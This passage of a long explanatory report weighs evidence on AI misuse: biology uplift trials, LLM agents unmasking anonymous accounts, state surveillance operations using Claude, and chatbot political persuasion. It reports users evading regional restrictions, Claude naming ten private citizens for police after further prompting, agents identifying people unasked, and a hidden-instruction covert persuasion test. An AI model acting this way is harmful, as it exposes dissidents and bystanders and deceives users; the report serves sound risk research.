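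This suggests that AI can let a trained biologist work competently in a neighbouring field. But five teams is a small sample, no team worked without AI as a comparison, and people are poor judges of what they would have managed without it. All five biologists also had the general training that a novice lacks.

Anthropic separately asked specialists to rate how much the model helped with imagined attacks, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. No expert has yet rated any Claude model as the equal of a world-leading expert. The reviewers found that the model was overconfident and sometimes presented guesses as figures. People tended to miss its errors and carry them forward unless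 they knew how to challenge it.

If only an expert would notice a model's remaining errors, each improvement will help trained people first. Beginners will benefit fully only when errors become so rare that nobody needs to catch them.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, saved trained people more time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise, in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably does not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but he doubts that this method will give warning before a later model crosses it.

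Other developers have also begun testing models on skills closer to practical lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw and often ambiguous results from routine experiments. OpenAI reports progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also remaining weaknesses. The tasks are closer than most exam questions to what a struggling beginner would ask, but they test only the model, so they don't measure how well a beginner would do with its help.

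### Recorded cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five operations in which working scientists evaded the company's regional restrictions to use Claude for biological research that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it judged that Claude's help ranged from clerical work to real research assistance. It took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models, not that a biological threat is imminent.

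### Which view each result supports

The 2024 trials and the Hong trial mostly support the view that AI adds little, at least for the models they tested. They suggest that most beginners fail with or without AI. They don't support the stronger claim that earlier tools already allowed the harm, since about 93% of the people with only the internet failed at the core tasks, in a laboratory that someone else had stocked. So few people succeeded that the trials can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the partial progress makes one fairly likely.

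The study by Zhang and colleagues supports the view that AI gives people abilities they lacked, but only for work that is completed on a computer. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial suggests the same, but on much weaker evidence. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis doesn't directly support either side, but it attributes some of the failures to model faults that developers have since reduced, which removes one reason to be confident that laboratory results will stay the same.

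For trained scientists, the results of 2026 fit best with the view that AI reduces the time and effort that research takes. Cutting 15 days of work to two is a large saving, but these people could have done the work anyway. The exercise with non-specialists hints that AI may also give people new abilities, since a biologist who can do a neighbouring specialist's work can do something he couldn't before, even if others already could. Anthropic's recorded cases also involve trained people with laboratories. They can't show how many novices have tried, but they suggest that trials of beginners leave out some of the users who matter most. None of the published laboratory trials has tested experienced people.

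More success in the laboratory would not necessarily raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the Hong trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, which is still a very large increase in a severe risk. Repeating the trial with current models, more time and some experienced participants would do more to settle the question than any further written test. If the share who finish stayed near 5%, the argument from tacit skill would be much stronger than it is now. If it rose several times over, it would be very hard to defend the claim that AI only repeats what a search engine offers.

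## Doxxing: does cheap identification change who is at risk?

A person can unmask an anonymous account from a desk, so doxxing has no practical barrier like the laboratory skills that stop most would-be makers of biological weapons. People could identify who was behind an anonymous account or record (deanonymization) long before language models existed, but few had the patience or training.

### Identification before language models

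Removing names from records protects people much less than one might expect. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. An 80-year span contains about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so in a postcode with 8,000 residents, most people have a combination that nobody else there has.

In 2008 Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Vitaly Shmatikov did something similar with film ratings that Netflix had published without its customers' names. They linked some of the customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb using only a handful of films. Lermen and colleagues describe both results and add that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

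These methods needed orderly data and a specialist to write the matching program. Amateurs could use people-search sites, which gather addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names from public records and sell them cheaply. But these sites are mostly useful to someone who already has a name. Volunteers on internet forums sometimes identified the person behind a pseudonym by pooling many hours of reading.

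Language models first automated the work of reading text for personal details. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. A later system called AutoProfiler extracted personal traits with 85% to 92% accuracy, but according to Lermen and colleagues, its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to match those traits to real identities.

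### Naming 338 accounts for a few dollars each

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could carry out the whole process of identifying someone from their posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description drawn from each user's posts. The agent searched the web and checked possible matches.

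It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Its recall (the share of all targets it identified correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of the names it gave that were correct) was 90%.

Each attempt took minutes and cost between $1 and $4, so the $3 price in the earlier invented example, where about 2,000 people were at risk, is realistic.

This fits Lermen and colleagues' view that AI mainly cuts the cost of identifying people, since the agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. They estimate that a person could need hours for each account, but they didn't have investigators try the same 338 accounts, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

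### What older software could and could not do

In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues used AI and an adapted version of the Netflix method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99% of the matches had to be correct, AI correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles and the older method matched 0.1%.

The gap is so large partly because the older method was designed for lists of ratings, and people on Hacker News write prose. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the older method with language models on ratings from 1,000 Netflix users. They gave each system a few of one user's ratings, with some errors added. With eight ratings, the older method found the right person at least 98% of the time, GPT-5 99% and Claude 4.5 97%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude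 53%, though Claude's results varied a lot between samples.

AI therefore adds little on structured data unless the clues are very sparse. It adds most where the clues are scattered through ordinary writing, which earlier software could not interpret well enough to match people. AI also removes the need for a specialist, since Ko and colleagues gave the agents only general instructions in plain English.

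Ko and colleagues also studied search histories that AOL published in 2006 with users' names removed. They chose 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they had picked promising cases, one should not expect the agent to identify a quarter of AOL users in general.

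Whether this counts as a new ability depends on what AI is compared with. Lermen and colleagues write that AI allows some attacks that were previously impossible. This can be reconciled with their point about cost if the first claim compares AI with older software and the second compares it with a patient person. AI mostly saves time for a doxxer who could spend a weekend on one account, but it gives someone who wants to unmask every member of a forum an ability that previously required a large staff.

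### Why truly anonymous accounts are harder

The owners of the 338 accounts had published their real names, so they had little reason to hide their employer, their city or the conferences they attended. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers but kept details such as institutions and interests. A person who fears exposure would probably reveal less or change some details.

Other tests suggest that the risk depends heavily on how much people reveal. On a Reddit forum about careers in software, where many people discuss work without naming employers or projects, the same kind of agent identified 9 of 36 users. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who has posted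 under the same pseudonym for ten years is at much greater risk than someone who has written a few dozen posts.

Anthropic's published interviews about how people use AI are a more realistic test, because the company had already removed identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative workers and people in other jobs, and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%.

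The 3.4% figure is far below 67%. An interview is a single conversation, while a Hacker News account can hold years of comments, and many of the people interviewed have no published papers that an agent could find. But 3.4% counts only the matches the researchers could verify, and nobody knows the true identities of the others. The agents may have missed many people who could be found, or correctly named some whose identities nobody could confirm.

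Researchers can't easily close this gap, because it would be unethical to unmask people who are really hiding. They can ask for consent, but then they may choose people who are easy to find. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested agents on 30 consenting computer scientists, chosen as a worst case because so much about them is public. We therefore know roughly how exposed people are when much about them is public, but much less about the people who most need anonymity.

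### When most targets can't be found

All 338 test accounts belonged to people the agent could in principle find, but real targets will include people who have left no trace connecting them to their posts. This affects precision as well as recall, because the agent may still name someone when it has no way to find the right person.

Suppose someone runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 can be found, and the agent names people correctly and wrongly at the same rates as in the test.

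| | 100 people who can be found | 900 people who can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named correctly | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Someone else named | 7 | 67 | 74 |
| No name given | 26 | 833 | 859 |

The agent gives 141 names, of which 67 are correct, so precision falls from 90% to about 47% even though the agent works as well as before. If p is the share of targets that can be found, precision is 0.67p / (0.67p + 0.074). This means 82% of the names would be correct if half the targets could be found, but only about 8% if 1 in 100 could.

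The weakest assumption is that the agent would name the wrong person just as often when no right answer exists. The test didn't check this, because every account in it had a right answer. In Lermen and colleagues' smaller Reddit tests, the share of wrong names ranged from 1 in 36 to 5 in 25. Precision in the example would be about 70% at the lowest of those rates and 25% at the highest.

Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated system, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about test accounts. They also estimate, from a test on Reddit accounts, that a system that names someone only when its confidence is very high would still find about 9% of the findable people, with 90% of its identifications correct, even if only one target in 10,000 could be found. A user can therefore keep most of the accuracy by giving up most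 of the identifications. Accepting less certain guesses will produce more names, including more wrong ones.

In the example, 1,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $4,000, or roughly $15 to $60 for each correct name. That is more than the $1 to $4 price of a single attempt, but probably still far less than a detective would charge. The buyer would also have to work out which half of the names were correct.

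### The people wrongly named

An agent that is wrong half the time is somewhat less of a threat to the person who wrote the posts, but in the example 74 other people would be blamed for things they never wrote. Their own caution online would not have protected them, because somebody else's posts led to their names.

If an agent misidentifies the owner of an anonymous account, the person it names will probably resemble the real owner. An agent looking for a nurse in Leeds who keeps bees will suggest someone else who fits that description, so her colleagues may find the accusation plausible. She can't easily prove that the account isn't hers. If the agent also supplies a fluent list of matching details, readers may take it as proof, even though every item could be true of both women.

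People made this mistake without AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly named a missing student as a suspect, and strangers sent abusive messages to his family. That search drew many volunteers because the crime was notorious, but one person with an AI agent could now make a similar mistake when trying to identify the author of a restaurant review.

Doxxers also have little reason to check whether they have the right person. An employer who dismisses the wrong person may have to pay compensation, but an anonymous doxxer who names the wrong person usually loses nothing. Frequent misidentification therefore doesn't stop the harm, and some of it falls on bystanders.

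When someone is correctly identified, the harm goes beyond the post that led others to look for them. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history is linked to a name, questions about illness, debt or a family crisis become part of that person's record. The same applies to an account where someone has discussed her divorce, her employer and her depression, trusting that she was anonymous.

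### Names that nobody asked for

An agent can also reveal someone's identity to a user who did not ask for it. Ko and colleagues tested agents by giving them anonymized records along with other material that contained matching clues. When they asked only for a harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When they asked for an identification, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20.

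For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to summarize an anonymous staff survey and compare it with some project reports. The summary could mention that one complaint appears to come from a particular engineer. If the manager meant no harm, this is a malfunction, not misuse. It becomes misuse if he then uses the chatbot to build a case against her, but by then the chatbot will already have named her.

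Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced these identifications but made the agents worse at their tasks. Honest users often want to match people's details across documents, as when a charity removes duplicate entries from a donor list. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking deliberate identification for a similar reason, since summarizing posts and comparing profiles look like ordinary work.

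### Governments that track their critics

Governments pursued critics abroad long before they had language models. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) reports that Freedom House, a US organization that monitors political rights, counted physical acts of repression by 48 governments in 103 host countries between 2014 and 2024. Some governments have tools that reveal far more than public posts do. Pegasus, a spyware program, gives its operator complete access to a device. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance*, Pegasus was probably running on Carine Kanimba's device while she talked with European officials about the release of her father, an imprisoned Rwandan dissident.

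Anthropic's September 2026 report describes surveillance operations by governments and their contractors that the company disrupted between January and July. In one, users who appeared to work for Chinese authorities compiled files on religious figures across Asia, from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, and noted anything that could be used as leverage. According to Anthropic, this work had once required many teams of analysts, but a single office using AI was producing thousands of investigations a month.

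In another operation, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to look for potential informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. He had it pick out people with money troubles, and he sought those with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. Claude then helped him write to candidates in the local dialect and translated their answers as they arrived. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

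In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic reports that he removed the step requiring a warrant before the system would write a file on a phone number. The finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so banning his account did not stop it.

Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation in the Syrian operation. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling, though it helped build many of their surveillance tools. In one Chinese case, it first refused to write a police report on potential troublemakers, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the police to control.

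In October, Pundyk and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to activists and journalists, analysed the cases that involved dissidents and exiles. According to the summary of their commentary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they think AI partly replaces the linguists, analysts and engineers that targeting such people used to require. They also warn that online surveillance could support physical surveillance and coercion. In the most worrying example, a Chinese state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. But Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's report does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

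These cases are good evidence that AI reduces the labor these operations need, but weaker evidence that it changes who is at risk. Anthropic found that in nearly every case the operators went after the same communities their governments had always targeted. Now that analysis takes less labor, they may be able to reach ordinary members of those communities as well as leaders, and the private citizens in the Chinese files are consistent with this. But nobody knows whether the same office would have left those people alone when it had more analysts and no AI.

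The evidence also comes from one company over a few months, and some of its conclusions about who was responsible are tentative. For example, the company judged with only low confidence that the person behind the Syrian operation was a contractor for Chinese state security.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT much like a diary to record a campaign against dissidents abroad. In one incident, operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, according to Tibetan Review's *Official’s ChatGPT use accidentally revealed China’s industry-scale transnational repression operation* (2026). People could run such a campaign without a chatbot, and the official's use of one helped to expose it.

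The people in these files often won't know they are in them. Google and Apple warn their own users about government attacks, but someone a government profiles with Claude may never have used Claude. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies warn whole communities, in languages their members understand.

### Stalkers who already know their victims

Many victims of stalking and repression don't depend on anonymity. Anstis (2026) interviewed and surveyed exiled women activists for *Security without Safety* and found that those who identified as queer had faced spyware, phishing, threats of gendered violence, sexual harassment and smear campaigns. An agent that turns pseudonyms into names doesn't help anyone smear an activist who already uses her own name, although a chatbot could help write the smears.

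The same is true of many stalkers, who often pursue a former partner. In August 2026 a Florida man pleaded guilty in a stalking case that began when OpenAI reported him to the FBI (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). He had told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. A plea agreement spared him prison, and he was sentenced to eight years' probation, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today.

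The public evidence doesn't show that a chatbot helped the stalker in this case find his victim, though headlines could give that impression. He already knew her interests and the places she often went. Investigators received a file containing only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot gave him any help. The case does show that a company that monitors its chatbot can sometimes alert the police in time.

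Cheap identification matters most for people whom a stranger dislikes but can't name, such as a woman who has argued about local politics under a pseudonym for years. The tests can't show how many people would have an agent look for her. None of the recorded cases above involves a private person who used a chatbot to unmask a stranger, so the evidence that ordinary people are being exposed this way is still much weaker than the evidence that they could be. Such cases would be hard to count because victims seldom learn how someone found them.

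## Manipulation: does AI persuade better than earlier means?

A persuasive chatbot needs its target to read what it writes and preferably to answer, whereas an AI agent can unmask someone who doesn't know it exists. Researchers have mostly studied persuasion once people are already reading and replying, by paying them to talk to a chatbot and measuring whether their opinions change.

### Persuasion, manipulation and units of opinion

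*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, most of the experiments test persuasion. They still matter for misuse because someone who wants to deceive voters can use the same persuasive ability while adding false claims or hiding their purpose.

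In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for several minutes and rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. Other researchers count the people who support a policy, so a 10-point effect means 10 more supporters per 100 people. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a whole group can move 10 points along a scale without anyone switching from opposition to support.

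Researchers often express effects in standard deviations so they can compare studies that use different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% of it, while an effect of 0.034 would move them to above 51%.

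### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest project of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, though they probably contained more material.

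Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The training that developers add afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a small open-weight model, of a size that can often run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

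Personalization added very little. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also age, gender and party. This raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point. These results give little support to the old fear that campaigns will sway voters by matching arguments to personal profiles. But a chatbot already tailors its argument when it answers each objection, so a profile may have little to add.

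Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But a later study found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence made it less persuasive.

A fact-check done mostly by AI rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs short of true ones.

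Lying therefore gives a persuader no great advantage, but it isn't much of a disadvantage either, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants found the ones promoting the theory more informative. Two protections limited the promotion, but both depend on whoever controls the model. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

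### Against debaters, canvassers and campaign videos

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 review of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as people on average. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a comparison that used newer models and much stronger human opponents, with 18,978 text conversations across four experiments. The opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

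AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders.

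AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when it had to keep to human speed and length. Canvassers normally speak rather than type, and can say well over 200 words in a minute and a half, so AI's lead might be smaller in speech, which these experiments did not test. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

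Campaign advertisements are a more realistic baseline than champion debaters, whom most voters never meet. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for chatbots and 5.9 for a video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play. The 5.9 is an estimate from an earlier study, where the video's effect was 9.7, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

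That earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for chatbots over human-made videos. The newer models may argue better. But they also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the older models, and reading that much takes longer than watching a 30-second advertisement.

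### Whether the change lasts and whether people act on it

Much of AI's persuasive effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the effects of a chatbot and of a three-minute video both shrank by a little over 40% in five weeks, so AI's effect was no more durable. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Two points is a surprising amount to remain many months after one short conversation, but a campaign would still do far better to talk to people just before they vote.

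In experiments during real elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates, and measured their candidate preferences. About six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in many cases across this study and a companion paper, opposition voters moved by 10 percentage points or more, though a stated preference can shift that much without changing a vote.

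AI can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Packing the conversation with facts was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

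If elections work the same way, AI might do more for a campaign by getting its supporters to vote than by converting its opponents. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and participants signed minutes after a conversation they were paid to have. In a separate test, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence for every £1 that participants could give, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

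### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota small sums to use it. After four weeks, when participants were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

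For 1,422 people, the chatbot now had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion by 1, which could easily be chance.

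Part of this tenfold gap arose because the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had never seen it mention the subject, and the researchers began showing everyone an economic news story and suggested topics about money. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. Adjusting for people who never received the argument doubles the estimated effect to 0.068, so the infrequent mentions explain a factor of about two in the gap.

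The covert arguments were also much shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with the 212 words the chatbot wrote in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but their opinions did not change more. The models were able to persuade people on this issue, since open conversations with them in a separate survey experiment moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

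Timing also affects the comparison, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, though this is a rough figure for a group that the researchers defined afterwards. They dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. If it had faded to 40%, as GPT-4o's effect did in a month, it would still have been about four times the covert effect.

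Basic income was a favourable topic for persuasion because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally when people discuss jobs or money. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. But they tested only one issue and one deliberately restrained method. A company could train a model to persuade instead of adding an instruction, slant its answers on many subjects at once, or continue for years with users who trust it more than people trust a chatbot they have used for a month. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

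More forceful persuasion would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, users in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that a company could swing opinion on an issue by quietly adding a line to its chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about what a company could do if it were willing to accept some risk of discovery.

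Tadepalli goes further and concludes that, since no effects are visible outside studies, persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. As with the 2024 elections, that conclusion is fair for dramatic effects but not for ones as small as the field experiment's.

### Who will talk to a persuader?

Some American campaigns tried AI text messaging before the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. To study how people react to such outreach, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine an approach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Participants read that they would talk to either a person or an AI chatbot, and that the stated purpose was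 either to inform or to persuade.

People judged AI outreach more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and thought worse of the organization behind it. But AI did not make them less willing to take part. Average willingness was slightly below the middle of the scale in both countries, whichever kind of partner they imagined. People also judged the outreach more harshly when it openly aimed to persuade, and in Britain this made them less willing to take part. Much of the reluctance therefore seems to concern political conversations in general.

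A campaign could pass its chatbot off as a person and avoid that disadvantage until someone found out. This would not make the chatbot more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself human or AI.

Voters may also start the conversation themselves. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some who asked for help with their ballots. Such requests are a tiny part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in late September 2026 about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

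A small share of conversations can still involve many people. On the field experiment's platform, only 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms, but that was 1,501 over eight weeks, or nearly one for every two participants. Some people probably had several, and everyone was paid to use the chatbot often, so the share of participants who discussed the midterms must have been well below half. People who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

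### The cost of one persuaded voter

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot, including the cost of finding the audience. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiment, the share of people who held the desired view was still about 5 percentage points higher a month later. Dividing the cost per conversation by that change ($3.68 ÷ 0.05) gives about $74 per persuaded voter.

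For video, they used a price of 5 cents per viewing. They also asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside a paid survey, since people watch advertisements less attentively at home. The median answer was 14%, but they based their estimate on the lowest, 1%. The table adds the estimate that the median would give.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
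|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video, keeping 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video, keeping 14% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

The published comparison, $48 to $74 for AI against $100 for traditional campaigning, depends on reducing the video's effect by 99% while leaving the chatbot's unchanged. With the experts' median answer, video is about seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may understate the effect of video and overstate that of chatbots. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the chatbot's cost, but not enough to close that gap.

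Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000.

### Strength, cost or reach

How much persuasive power AI adds depends on what its user could do without it. A campaign with excellent canvassers might gain 6 points per text conversation by replacing them with AI. A small group with no canvassers could gain the full 13 points, if it can find people willing to talk. AI's advantage over any human writer is real, but it comes from supplying information faster, which is not evidence of a special power over people's minds.

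AI cuts the cost of a persuasive conversation far more than the cost of a whole campaign. Suppose a human persuader earns $20 an hour and talks to each person for ten minutes. Each conversation costs $3.33, more than 60 times the 5 cents it costs with AI. But if finding the person costs $3.63 either way, AI lowers the total only from $6.96 to $3.68, or by a little under half. Cheaper models can't reduce it much further, because nearly all of the remaining cost is for finding people.

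The most distinctive feature of AI persuasion is therefore its ability to converse with everyone, which earlier campaigns lacked. So far this ability is mostly potential, because few people accept an invitation to talk. Companies whose chatbots people already use don't need to invite anyone, but the field experiment suggests they would gain little by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for has chosen the subject and wants a full answer, so the exchange is much more like the open conversation that moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If such requests become common, the paid experiments will be a better guide to AI's influence than they are now.

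## False news: does a larger supply mislead more people?

A fake news report can mislead someone who only glances at it, whereas a chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. AI makes such reports much cheaper to produce. Whether this misleads more people depends on four things that are easy to confuse: how much false content people make, how much of it others see, how much of it they believe, and what they then do.

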